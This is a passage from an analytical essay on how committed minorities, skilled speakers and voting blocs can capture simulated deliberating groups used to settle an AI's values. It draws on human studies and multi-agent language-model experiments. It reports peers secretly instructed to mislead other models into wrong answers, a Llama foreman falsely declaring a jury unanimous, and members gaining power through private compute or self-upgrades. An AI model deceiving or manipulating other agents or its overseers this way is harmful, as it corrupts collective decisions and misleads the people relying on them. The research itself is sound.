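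In five groups the committed minority was 21 percent or less, and the established name survived in all of them. On average, only 6 percent of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups the minority made up 25 to 31 percent, and most of the ordinary participants switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate changed the outcome.

Centola and colleagues did not regard 25 percent as a universal threshold. Their model assumes that people choose whichever name has worked best in the encounters they remember, and the threshold rises as people remember more encounters. It stays well below half even when they remember more than 100, so giving simulated members excellent memories would not by itself protect the group from a minority bloc.

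The threshold varies far more with language models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), 24 copies of a model, or 48 in one case, played a similar game with letters of the alphabet. Each copy saw its most recent encounters and gained points for matching its partner. After a population had settled on one letter, the researchers introduced copies that always chose the other. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3 70B (one agent in 48) to 67 percent for Llama 2 70B.

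Much of this variation came from the letters. Each population favoured one letter, even when individual copies showed no preference on their first move, and a minority pushing that letter needed far fewer members than one pushing against it. With Llama 3.1 70B, the population abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. If language models stand in for people in a simulated group, a tiny minority may appear to have taken over the discussion when the models already tended towards its position.

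In all these games, the names and letters are arbitrary and players gain only by matching, so once a new name is common they have every reason to use it. But someone who thinks animal suffering matters a great deal has a reason to hold out. Centola and colleagues accepted that emotional commitment could add resistance in real life, though the threshold rose only slightly when they built a bias towards the established name into their model. The thresholds probably apply better to members who mainly want the group to agree than to members who care which answer it reaches. After a few decades of discussion, a simulated group might well contain many members of the first kind.

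### When stubbornness prevents a decision

So far the stubborn members have had an audience willing to move. If many members are stubborn, or if the others give them no weight, the group may simply get stuck. (Under a unanimity rule a member can also hold out deliberately to get a better result, but that takes calculation as well as stubbornness.)

*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) restaged *12 Angry Men* with language models. Twelve agents received the case file and the personalities of the film's jurors, and voted after every twelve turns. A run ended when they were unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no change, which counted as a hung jury. The experiment had three versions: one with the film's opening votes of eleven to one, one in which the jurors chose their own opening votes, and one with an added instruction to be open-minded. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each ran every version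 three times, for 18 runs in total.

Seventeen of the 18 juries hung, and the other, made up of Llama 4 Scout jurors who had chosen their own opening votes, acquitted. Juror 8 made the arguments he makes in the film, and the others acknowledged them but rarely changed their votes. Asking jurors to be open-minded raised the average number of vote changes per run from 2 to 6 for Llama 4 Scout, but GPT-4o stayed at 1. In some runs, mostly with Llama, the foreman falsely declared the jury unanimous and the agents began writing an ending to the story. A designer should evidently count the votes rather than trust a member's summary of them.

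Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o is more rigid because its developers trained it more heavily on human feedback. That is possible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and their developers haven't published enough detail to show whether this is the cause. Both models are also old now, and with three runs per version, the exact averages mean little. The jurors' personalities may also explain some of the rigidity, since several are meant to be stubborn.

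Newer models can be much more flexible. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) placed 36 agents in a network and gave them 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if everyone chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if everyone chose the other, and nothing if they failed to agree. Six open models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games, while ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 129 of 180.

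The researchers counted a move as stubborn whenever an agent chose a different colour from most of its neighbours. Across all the games, the rate of stubborn moves correlated at −0.44 with reaching consensus. This fits the idea that stubbornness blocks agreement, but some of the correlation is unavoidable with this measure, because a group that has not yet agreed has more agents who differ from their neighbours. The figure also pools very different models, of which ChatGPT 5.6-sol was both the least stubborn and the most successful.

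Low stubbornness did not guarantee agreement either. When the network was made of tight cliques and the agents could not send messages, ChatGPT 5.6-sol failed to reach agreement in any of its 30 games. Agents that follow their neighbours can end up in clusters that agree internally but not with each other, and then an agent has to go against its local majority to break the deadlock.

In another version, Jones and colleagues gave the five best-connected agents a different preferred colour from the other 31. This minority never won, although well-connected minorities have often won when people play. The open models agreed in 26 of 180 games, always on the majority's colour. This doesn't show that language models resist committed minorities, because the five agents only preferred their colour. They were free to give in, and giving in paid them £0.15.

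A member can also be stubborn about a view they have never stated. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three agents diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and revise their answers over five rounds. In the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, no view can leave the range of the starting views. Yet in one run, all three agents began with a probability of about 0.6 for the correct diagnosis and rose to 0.93. They explain such cases by adding a hidden anchor to the model, a belief that keeps pulling an agent whatever its neighbour says.

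The evidence for anchors is clear for only one of the three language models tested. With Llama 3.1 70B, views left the starting range by more than ten percentage points in 77 percent of runs, and a mathematical model with anchors predicted new runs much better than one without. For the other two, adding anchors barely improved the predictions or made them worse. The experiment didn't measure deadlock, but the mathematics suggests how anchors could cause it. Members pulled towards different hidden beliefs will stop short of agreeing, as members attached to their opening views do in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Members who share an anchor, as copies of one language model might, can move together to a view that none of them held at the start, and the designer couldn't foresee this from their opening views.

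### Do people really average their views?

The obvious objection is that people do not average each other's views. They weigh arguments and ignore views that seem absurd. They also get tired of repetition, and most of us would stop listening to a colleague fixed at 100 by about the fifth of 22 rounds. Sometimes people move further from that person's position out of irritation.

The DeGroot result depends on the open members continuing to listen to the fixed member. Suppose the weight they give that member starts at 0.1 and halves every round. The eight members then move from 20 to about 35 and stop. If the weight falls more slowly, to 0.1/t in round t, the fixed member still wins in the end, but needs about five billion rounds to close nine-tenths of the gap. The fixed member wins completely only if the sum of the weights over all rounds grows without limit, so a group that learns to discount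 repetition fairly quickly is safe from complete takeover by this route. The weight might last longer if it came from fluency or status, which remain after the member runs out of arguments.

Ignoring extreme views also helps. In bounded-confidence models, members listen only to people whose views are close to their own, so members at 20 would ignore someone fixed at 100. But a patient member could get around this, and look unusually open-minded, by claiming to hold a moderate view and shifting it gradually, always staying close enough for the others to listen.

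The Friedkin-Johnsen model has some experimental support in people. Proskurnikov and Tempo report that, unlike many models of opinion formation, it has passed tests on small and medium-sized groups. A simulated group of nine is about that size, but no experiment has followed people through anything like centuries of discussion.

The evidence for language models is mixed. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), He and colleagues ran 20-round discussions and found that most of the models they tested roughly followed Friedkin-Johnsen, with Mistral Large the main exception. The agents' average openness to others was above 80 percent, which means an attachment below 20 percent. At 20 percent, the eight members in the worked example would settle at about 43. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), Abedini, Mavali and colleagues also found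 a close fit to Friedkin-Johnsen, and showed that one sufficiently stubborn and persuasive agent could take over a group.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found that groups usually agreed at roughly the speed the DeGroot model predicts, but not on the view it predicts. The view they settled on depended mainly on the topic and the models' biases, and hardly at all on their starting views.

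Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight fairly small models revised their stated probabilities after hearing from a peer, in 73,080 exchanges. The models sometimes moved away from the peer's view, or beyond both views, which no kind of averaging allows. Averaging predicted a single step reasonably well but got the group's final beliefs wrong, because small biases added up over many steps. In simulations based on these measurements, populations of four of the eight models came to believe false claims confidently without anyone pushing them.

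These were small models revising a number after reading a short message, so the result may not carry over to stronger models that argue at length. But it suggests that keeping stubborn members out of a group of language models would not be enough, because the group could still drift into confident agreement on something false.

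## How do confident and skilled speakers come to dominate a discussion?

In the averaging models, a member's power depends on how much weight the others give their view, but the equations don't explain those weights. In real discussions, people often listen most to whoever talks the most, speaks first, sounds sure or has the highest status. A skilled speaker can also gain influence by choosing how to describe the question. People with these advantages sometimes have better reasons too, but when they don't, the result is a persuasion asymmetry. Some of the effects are large in experiments on people and on language models, although well-run public forums seem to have mostly avoided them.

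### Talking more

According to the babble hypothesis, groups pick their leaders by how much people say, regardless of its quality. MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Testing the babble hypothesis* on small groups of university students doing a task together. A trait such as intelligence might make someone both talkative and a good leader, but speaking time still affected who emerged as leader after they accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. Men also received about one more vote than women on average, according to the World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021). A newer study with a different task, *Signaling with babble?*, suggests that part of the gender gap may come from how listeners interpret speaking time.

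A group can accept someone as its leader and still ignore their opinions, so it helps to ask about influence directly. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 people into 94 groups of five and asked each group to choose the most just way to redistribute money that its members would earn later in the session. Afterwards each participant privately named the group's most influential member. In the researchers' model, someone who took 30 percent of the talking time got about three times as many of these votes as a similar person who took 10 percent. The researchers didn't assign talking time at random, so some people may have talked more because the others already deferred to them.

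Long arguments can sway language models as well. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent answer multiple-choice questions after reading the answers and reasons of five peers. They secretly instructed some peers to defend a particular wrong answer. With one misleading peer, lengthening its argument from a sentence to three paragraphs lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, by 3 to 4 percentage points on questions about social bias. The accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5 14B fell by about 10 points when the accompanying passage contained the answer, but barely fell when the passage left the question open. Three paragraphs can give more reasons than one sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that length alone was responsible.

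### Speaking first

Early speakers can decide the outcome even if everyone is sincere and reasons well. In a simple formal model, members judge whether a factual claim is true, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70 percent of the time. They announce their conclusions one after another. If the first two agree, the third should side with them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later member is in the same position, so they all repeat the opening view, and the group never learns what evidence the third and later members had.

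Economists call it an information cascade when people repeat what earlier speakers said even though their own evidence points the other way. If each member's evidence is right 70 percent of the time, and members follow their own evidence whenever the two sides are exactly balanced, a long line of speakers will end up repeating the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time (0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²)). If nine such members voted without hearing each other, the majority would be wrong only about 10 percent of the time.

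The model exaggerates the problem for real deliberations, where people can explain their evidence and speak more than once. But it is probably more accurate when members have only a vague intuition to report. In the group choosing a weight for animal welfare, a member who privately leans towards 60 may hear two people say 10, decide that the intuition was wrong, and never mention it.

### Sounding certain

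Listeners have a good reason to trust confident people more, since people who know a subject well are often sure of their answers. But a speaker can sound sure without knowing more than the rest of the group.

Suppose one member thinks the right weight for animal welfare is 20, another thinks it is 80, and each reports a typical error of 10 points. A listener who trusts them equally will settle on 50. If the member at 80 instead claims a typical error of only 5, the listener will move to 68, although neither member has offered a new argument. This is because the standard way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by one divided by the square of its typical error, so the second estimate now counts four times as much as the first.

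That would be the correct response if the claim of greater precision were true. People can eventually tell whether a weather forecaster is overconfident by comparing the forecasts with the weather. There is no comparable check on a judgement about how much animals matter, so a simulated group could keep giving an overconfident member too much weight for as long as it deliberated.

Karpowitz and colleagues asked participants beforehand how confident they were in their speaking ability. Once the researchers accounted for talking time, this confidence had only a small estimated effect on perceived influence, and the effect could easily have been due to chance. Confident people may therefore gain much of their influence by talking more. But confidence in one's speaking ability differs from sounding sure about a particular claim, so the experiment doesn't rule out that sounding sure has a separate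 effect.

### Expertise and status

A group should usually give extra weight to a member who knows more, as the jury in *12 Angry Men* did when a juror explained how people use switchblades. Juries also seem to use status as a substitute for knowledge, though it is a poor one. *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) reviews jury research in which the foreperson was almost always a man, and usually had more education, a higher income and a more prestigious job than the other jurors. Better-educated jurors also spoke more and discussed the facts more often, but they contributed only marginally more facts. Jurors who made more remarks tended to have more influence on the rest of the jury.

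How far status matters depends on the setting. In the groups of five that Karpowitz and colleagues studied, an equal share of the conversation would have been 20 percent each. They randomly varied the number of women and whether the group decided by majority or unanimity:

| Members | Decision rule | Average share per man | Average share per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| One woman, four men | Majority | 22% | 13% |
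| One woman, four men | Unanimity | 21% | 18% |
| Four women, one man | Majority | 18% | 20% |
| Four women, one man | Unanimity | 29% | 18% |

Requiring unanimity helped a lone woman take part almost equally, but it also let a lone man speak for far more than his share of the time. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because every participant was white and the discussions averaged only about 25 minutes. But they do show that personality doesn't fix a person's share of the conversation. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant identify interruptions as one mechanism. Under majority rule, when women were few, they received more negative than positive interruptions while speaking, and then both they and others saw them as less influential.

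An accurately simulated person would share the real person's habits, so a simulation of someone who defers to professors would also defer to them. A designer could hide everyone's identity, but some differences in ability would still show in what people wrote.

The experiment by Ko and colleagues suggests that ability can make a false argument more convincing. With three misleading peers, Qwen2.5 7B answered 75 percent of the social-bias questions correctly when the peers also ran on Qwen2.5 7B, 70 percent when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B, and 67 percent when they ran on GPT-4o. The agent wasn't told which model had written what, so it was presumably responding to the arguments rather than to reputation. The more capable peers were more persuasive but just as wrong as the others, whereas in ordinary life more capable speakers are more often right, so trusting good arguments usually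 helps the listener.

Similarity seems to matter too. On a set of difficult exam questions, misleading peers running on Qwen2.5 14B hurt the smaller Qwen model's performance slightly more than those running on GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is generally more capable. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model finds arguments more persuasive when they resemble its own style. If that is right, a member who reasons and talks like most of the group could have an advantage unrelated to whether it is correct.

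### Framing the question

A member can change the result by deciding where the discussion starts. If the group starts at 0 and asks what would justify giving animals any weight, supporters of a high number have to defend every step up. If it starts at 100 and asks what would justify treating an animal's pain as less important than a person's, supporters of a low number have to defend every step down. Both questions are fair, but a member who is good at framing will get the group to adopt the one that favours their side, possibly without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

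The best recent evidence on which arguments move human groups is encouraging. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examined a 2021 event in which 617 people, in 116 small online groups, discussed political, economic and climate reforms. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions. A language model scored 6,232 statements from the transcripts on whether they supported the proposal, how well they justified their position, and whether they added anything new.

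Groups moved towards the views that their members expressed. Support was scored from 0 (opposition) to 2 (agreement). Each extra point in a group's average was associated with a shift of 1.6 points towards the proposal. Among participants who never spoke on the topic, the shift was still about 1.2 points. The link was stronger when people justified what they said. If a group's average justification score was one point higher, on a scale of 1 to 5, each extra point of support was associated with a shift of about 2.1 points instead of 1.6. The novelty of what they said made no detectable difference.

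This may show that good reasons have more effect than bare assertions, but the language model scored justification by whether a statement contained examples or anecdotes, so a member with a moving story could score as well as one with a sound argument. The study also didn't control who said what. Some people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing materials and then spoken in favour of their new view. And because the analysis uses group averages, we can't tell from it whether one member or many moved a group.

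Ko and colleagues tested style more directly by telling three misleading peers to stress their own credibility, argue in a logical form, or appeal to emotion. None of these styles made the peers more effective against Qwen2.5 7B, and in some cases the styles slightly helped it answer correctly. Qwen2.5 14B was more sensitive to style. Appeals to credibility and logic further lowered its accuracy on exam questions, and all three styles lowered it by up to 7 more points on social-bias questions that the accompanying passage didn't settle. Style had no effect on questions that the passage did settle. Questions about values are probably more like the unsettled ones, since they have no passage in which to look up the answer.

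### Pressure to agree

People sometimes go along with a group even when they can see that it is wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which of several lines matched another in length, after confederates had all given the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with the wrong answer about a third of the time, though people judging alone almost never made a mistake. When one ally answered correctly, these errors fell by about three-quarters.

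Ko and colleagues modelled part of their experiment on Asch's. The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly as the number of misleading peers rose. The first two columns of results are for questions about gender identity. When the passage doesn't settle such a question, the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

| Misleading peers out of five | Passage leaves the answer open | Passage contains the answer | Science and mathematics exam |
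|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 93 | 54 |
| 1 | 98 | 93 | 51 |
| 2 | 96 | 91 | 48 |
| 3 | 83 | 66 | 41 |
| 4 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| 5 | 17 | 39 | 20 |

One or two misleading peers reduced accuracy only slightly, but it fell quickly once misleading peers were a majority. o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, showed the same pattern. On open questions about race, its accuracy fell from 99 percent with no misleading peers to 67 percent with three and 28 percent with five.

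The setup may partly explain how these agents behaved. They were told to combine their peers' views into one conclusion, saw those views only once, and were not warned that some peers might be misleading. The models are also old now. In one example, an agent that had to explain its choice wrote that it was following the majority. But most of the agents gave no explanation, and such explanations may not reveal what changed an answer.

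Following a majority is often reasonable. Suppose six people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of one another. If the other five all disagree with you, the odds are about 30 to 1 that they are right. But if four of them copied the fifth, you face only one independent opinion, and the odds are even. So a fluent speaker who wins over a few members early may not have to persuade the rest. They will see a majority and reasonably infer that it is probably right, without knowing that its opinion came from one person.

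This pressure usually works against minorities. Karpowitz and colleagues cite research in which minorities rarely persuade majorities in small groups. They also cite a 1983 mock-jury study by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, in which jurors changed their views more when the verdict had to be unanimous. Those extra changes are hard to interpret because a unanimity rule forces the majority to listen to the last dissenter but also gives everyone else a reason to press that person to give in. A count of changed votes doesn't distinguish between these effects.

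### Forums in which nobody dominates

The findings from juries and laboratories don't hold for every kind of discussion. In a Deliberative Poll, a representative sample of the public discusses an issue in small moderated groups, questions experts, and answers a survey before and afterwards. Siu analysed five of these polls in the United States, with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. Men and women spoke about equally. In the poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each, and white participants for 13.

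The groups also did not consistently adopt the opinions of their more privileged members. They moved towards the average male opinion 51.5 percent of the time and towards the average opinion of college graduates 54 percent of the time, both close to chance. In one of the five polls, though, 71 percent of groups moved towards the graduates. Siu also checked whether people moved towards the members who talked most, whatever their background, and found no statistically significant effect in any of the polls. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) looked at 21 Deliberative Polls, with 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, and also found no routine or strong movement towards the views of the socially advantaged.

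Moderation is probably part of the reason these groups do so much better than juries. In the four online polls that Siu studied, moderators could mute speakers and move people in the queue. Another likely reason is that participants in a Deliberative Poll don't have to agree on anything. They give their final opinions in a private survey, so a dissenter has little reason to give in. A simulated group has to return an answer, so it could copy the moderation more easily than the freedom to keep disagreeing.

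These studies also mostly test whether one kind of person has an advantage over another on average. If some groups followed a charismatic man and others a charismatic woman, the averages for men and women could be equal even though every group had a dominant member. Siu's test of talking time partly addresses this problem, but a charismatic member can dominate without talking longer than the others.

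Another reassuring result from Goyal and colleagues has the same problem. At two larger events, with a total of 7,871 participants, discussion changed the order of participants' opinions, from lowest to highest, more than answering the survey twice did. This was true for 97 percent of the questions at one event and 93 percent at the other. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards one dominant opinion, the order would have stayed the same. But the researchers compared all the participants at an event together, across hundreds of small groups, so the order would also have changed if each group had followed its own dominant speaker, with some groups moving up and others down.

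### Why a simulated group may be more vulnerable

Juror 8 had one afternoon with eleven strangers, but a skilled speaker who spent centuries with the same people would have time to learn how each of them thinks and which arguments each finds hard to resist.

Practice can make a speaker more persuasive without giving them better reasons. Suppose the persuasiveness of a member's drafts follows a bell curve. The most persuasive of 10 drafts will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the most persuasive of 1,000 about 3.2, and the most persuasive of a million about 4.9. If persuasiveness has nothing to do with truth, the most persuasive draft is no more likely to be true than any other. The gains slow as the number of drafts grows, but a member who can produce a million drafts to a rival's thousand would still typically have an advantage of about 1.7 standard deviations,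 which could be enough to settle a close argument.

Computing tools could make this inequality much larger, since a member with enough computing power could predict how the others would react before speaking to them. If the founder in Christiano's proposal kept the unlimited computer private, even for a good reason such as preventing accidents, they would have an enormous advantage in every later argument. QACI's copies have less chance to practice arguing because they share no memories, though they could still record in their notes which arguments worked.

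Members might also upgrade themselves. Roger Dearnaley's essay *3. Uploading* argues that this would be disastrous among human uploads. Uploads would have ordinary human motives and compete with one another, but would be much easier to modify than biological people, so whoever improved fastest could end up in charge of everyone. In Dearnaley's example, someone who raises their own IQ to 1,000 is still helpless against a person with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. IQ scores are meaningless at that level, but the argument only requires a large gap in intelligence. Dearnaley thinks superhuman powers of persuasion would turn out badly even if their owner meant to use them only for good.

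The essay's remedy is a legal system run by a well-aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload. A simulated group can't easily borrow this idea, because the designers are asking the group what a well-aligned AI should pursue, and they would need the answer before the discussion began. They could instead forbid upgrades, which Dearnaley also considers. That would be safer, but the questions may be too hard for ordinary human minds. Giving everyone the same upgrades at the same time might be a reasonable compromise, provided that no member can use them much faster than the others.

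### Can listeners keep up?

Over a long deliberation, listeners would also learn which speakers exaggerate, leave out inconvenient facts or never admit a mistake. They could compare notes and use their own software to search for the best objection to whatever they had just heard. Checking an argument is often easier than inventing one, as with mathematical proofs, so better tools for everyone might help listeners more than speakers. If so, a simulated group would become harder to dominate over time.

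This is a good reply when listeners can check a speaker's claim, such as how many animals live on farms. It is less clear what software should look for when a speaker says that suffering matters only in creatures able to plan for the future, since people who reject that claim disagree about what is wrong with it.

Ko and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of what happens when speakers and listeners both become more capable. With three misleading peers instead of none, accuracy on the social-bias questions fell by about 17 points when every agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, and by 24 points when they all ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. The losses were about 20 points for GPT-4o mini and 18 for the more capable GPT-4o. So giving both sides a better model didn't reliably protect the listener. Listeners did do better when their model was more capable than the speakers' model. Qwen2.5 14B answered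 79 percent of the questions correctly when its misleading peers ran on the smaller model, and 69 percent when they ran on its own. The reply relies mainly on listeners learning whom to trust, but these agents read a single round of messages and had no chance to do that, so a longer experiment might favour listeners more.

A speaker may still dominate the group even if most listeners can keep up. Under a median rule, a speaker in a group of nine needs only four allies, so they can concentrate on the four members who learn most slowly or have the weakest tools, without having to persuade the other four.

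## When do blocs form, and what happens to the outvoted?

Under majority rule, five of nine members can decide everything. Suppose the group has to answer ten yes-or-no questions about what the AI should value, and the same five members outvote the other four every time. The four lose on all ten questions, although they are 44 percent of the group.

The damage comes from repeating the same split. If every member were equally likely to favour either answer, independently on each question, each member would be on the winning side about 64 percent of the time and would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of losing all ten. Majority rule also doesn't account for how much members care, so the five win even if they barely care about a question and the four would give up almost anything else to win it.

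Nobody in this example lies or manipulates anyone. Whether the outcome is capture depends on whether the members would endorse settling ten questions by ten separate majority votes. Anyone who expected to be among the four probably wouldn't endorse that.

### Shared values and the choice of members

Five members of a group of nine may vote alike just because they agree. They are a bloc only if they coordinate, but the other four are outvoted either way. Whoever picks the members can produce such a majority without meaning to, for example by recruiting five people from the same profession or circle of friends.

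A simulated group can also contain near-duplicates, since copying a member may take almost no effort. In the group choosing a weight for animal welfare, adding six copies of the member who favours 80 would raise the median from 30 to 80 and the average from 40 to 56, even though every member reports honestly and no new opinion has been added. In Christiano's proposal, the first modelled person can create copies of themselves, and could do so for innocent reasons, such as wanting colleagues who are easy to work with.

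### Vote trading

People who disagree can form a bloc by exchanging votes. Suppose the nine members are split into three trios. One wants more weight for animals, another wants more weight for the distant future, and the third opposes both. The numbers are the gain or loss for each member of a trio if a proposal passes.

| | Animals proposal | Future proposal | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals trio | +3 | −1 | +2 |
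| Future trio | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Third trio | −4 | −4 | −8 |

Each proposal would fail 6 to 3 on its own. If the first two trios agree to support each other's proposals, both pass 6 to 3. Six people gain 2 each and three people lose 8 each, so the group loses 12 overall. If each member of the third trio lost only 1 per proposal, the same trade would leave the group 6 better off. Trading votes is therefore not always harmful, but the traders have no reason to consider how much everyone else loses.

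Trading can even hurt the traders. Suppose there are six proposals, and each pair of trios makes a trade like this one. Every member gains 2 from each of their own trio's two trades but loses 8 from the trade between the other two trios, ending up 4 worse off than if nobody had traded. A trio that refused to trade would do even worse, because it would lose 8 and gain nothing. The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams described this paradox in 1973.

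### When like-minded people talk to each other

Discussion can turn a loose leaning into a firm bloc. Sunstein's *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) reviewed evidence that groups tend to move towards a more extreme point in the direction they already leaned. In an example from Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, groups estimate, on a scale from 0 to 8, how likely a product is to reach a sales target. A group whose median estimate is 6 before discussion will usually settle on 7, and one whose median is 3 will usually settle on 2.

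Sunstein proposes two main explanations. One is social influence, since people care what others in the group think of them. The other is that members of a like-minded group mostly know arguments for the view they already favour. Suppose five members lean towards giving animals a low weight. Each knows three arguments for it that the others haven't heard, and they all know the same single argument against it. After a thorough discussion, each knows fifteen arguments for a low weight and one against. They may all be responding sensibly to what they have heard.

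*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Residents of Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. If the two sides had then joined a single group, they would have started further apart than if they had not first talked among themselves.

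Deliberative Polls, which also study people rather than models, give a different result. *DeliberationBench* (2026) replicated an earlier finding that these polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. Conversations with language models had no detectable effect of this kind. Sunstein noted in 1999 that groups in the polls run by James Fishkin, who developed the format, did not systematically polarize. He attributed this to the briefing materials, which presented claims from several sides, whereas participants in the experiments he reviewed supplied all the arguments themselves. The membership probably matters too, because a Deliberative Poll mixes people who would otherwise sort themselves into separate groups.

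The findings are consistent with each other if polarization mostly happens when people hear only one side. A designer could then reduce polarization by mixing members with different views and giving them balanced materials. But Sunstein pointed out that it is hard to say which mix of views is appropriate without first taking a position on the question being discussed. For example, the designer of a group deciding how much animals matter would have to decide whether to include people who think animals don't matter at all, and if so, how many. Indirect normativity is supposed to spare the designer that decision.

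Language model agents seem to err toward agreeing on a middle position. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), four agents began with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and discussed a question until they agreed. Human groups that start out leaning one way, as this one did, tend to become more extreme. Over 24 runs, the agents' average rating moved by only −0.09, and in 21 runs it finished between 1 and 2. Telling agents to say what they really thought made them talk two and a half times as much, but their ratings still ended near the middle of the starting range. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) found that over 362 debates, agents running on a small Llama model usually reached similar positions without being told to seek agreement.

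This may just show that chatbots are agreeable. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) concludes that language-model agents poorly reproduce the pattern of agreement in a human group. A designer who rehearsed a deliberation with language models might therefore see no blocs and wrongly expect none among simulated people. But language models can divide into camps if they choose whom to talk to. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes simulations by Piao and colleagues in which thousands of agents preferred partners who shared their initial stance and split into like-minded clusters.

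### Why no winning coalition is safe

Suppose the nine members divide 90 units of the AI's effort by majority vote, and each cares only about the share that goes to their favourite cause. Five of them agree to take 18 units each and leave the other four with nothing. The excluded four can then offer one of the five 20 units and keep 17.5 each. All five members of the new coalition prefer this division, so it wins. The four who lost their 18 units can now make an offer of their own.

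A majority can outvote any division of the units, because at least one member has a positive share and the other eight would all gain by taking it and splitting it among themselves. Even an equal division of 10 units each loses to one that gives five members 18 each. The result therefore depends on which proposals come up, in what order, and when the voting stops.

A chairperson who controls those things can go from 10 units to 86 in two majority votes. Suppose each of nine members starts with 10 units. The chair first proposes to take everything from four members and give it to another four, who would then have 20 each. Those four vote yes, and so does the chair, whose own share stays at 10. The chair then proposes to give 1 unit to each of the members who now have nothing, take everything from those with 20, and keep the remaining 86. The members with nothing prefer 1 unit to none, so this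 also passes 5 to 4.

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), Riker argued that winning coalitions will tend to be just large enough to win. If five members can win a prize of 90 units, they get 18 each, but with a sixth member they would get only 15, so they have no reason to admit another. His argument assumes a fixed prize, full information, and members who can divide the prize freely. People who aren't sure of their allies will want a few spare votes. When the members value different things, the prize isn't fixed, and a larger coalition might have more to share.

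Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that majority voting can be unstable even when voters aren't dividing anything among themselves. Suppose the options vary along two or more dimensions, such as the weight for animals and the weight for future people, and each voter always votes for whichever of two options is closer to their ideal point. Unless the ideal points balance in a very special way, someone who controls the agenda can lead the group from any option to any other through a series of majority votes.

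The theorem does not apply when the group chooses along a single scale. The median then beats every alternative, so the group that chooses only a weight for animals has a stable answer of 30. The theorem also assumes that members vote on each proposal without considering later ones. If the members who gained from the chair's first proposal had foreseen the second, they would have voted against the first. In 1986, McKelvey showed that voters who look ahead tend to keep the outcome near the middle of their views. Simulated people with centuries to think would presumably look ahead, though perhaps not as far as a member with better tools.

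### Votes are not the same as power

A bloc gains influence beyond its number of votes because it can change the outcome of more decisions. The Banzhaf index measures this by counting how often a voter could change the result by switching, across all possible combinations of yes and no votes.

With nine independent members and simple majority rule, each member can tip the result in 27 percent of the combinations of the others' votes. If three members agree to settle their differences privately and vote together as their own majority decides, their bloc can tip the result in 78 percent of combinations. Each of its members controls the bloc half the time, when the other two disagree, and so can tip the result in 39 percent. Each of the six outsiders can now do so in only 16 percent. Members therefore have a reason to join a bloc even if it sometimes outvotes them, and outsiders have a reason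 to form one in response. If five members form such a bloc, three of them can decide for all nine.

The decision threshold matters as much as the number of votes. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated negotiations between the three parties that formed the Flemish government in 2019, which together held 70 of the parliament's 124 seats. The table shows each party's share of power among the three when a decision needs a majority of their 70 seats and when it needs a majority of the whole parliament.

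| Party | Seats | Share of seats | Power if 36 seats are needed | Power if 63 seats are needed | Influence in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 35 | 50% | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| CD&V | 19 | 27% | 20% | 33% | 32% |
| Open Vld | 16 | 23% | 20% | 33% | 28% |

When 36 seats are enough, N-VA needs only one of its two partners, and those smaller parties are equally powerful even though one has three more seats. All three parties are needed when the coalition must have 63 seats, and they are then equally powerful.

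The last column comes from language models trained on the parties' manifestos to argue as partisans. The models negotiated 22 policy areas, and the researchers traced clauses of the final agreement back to the manifestos. N-VA came first in all three runs. The score counts every clause equally, however minor, so it is only a rough measure of who won.

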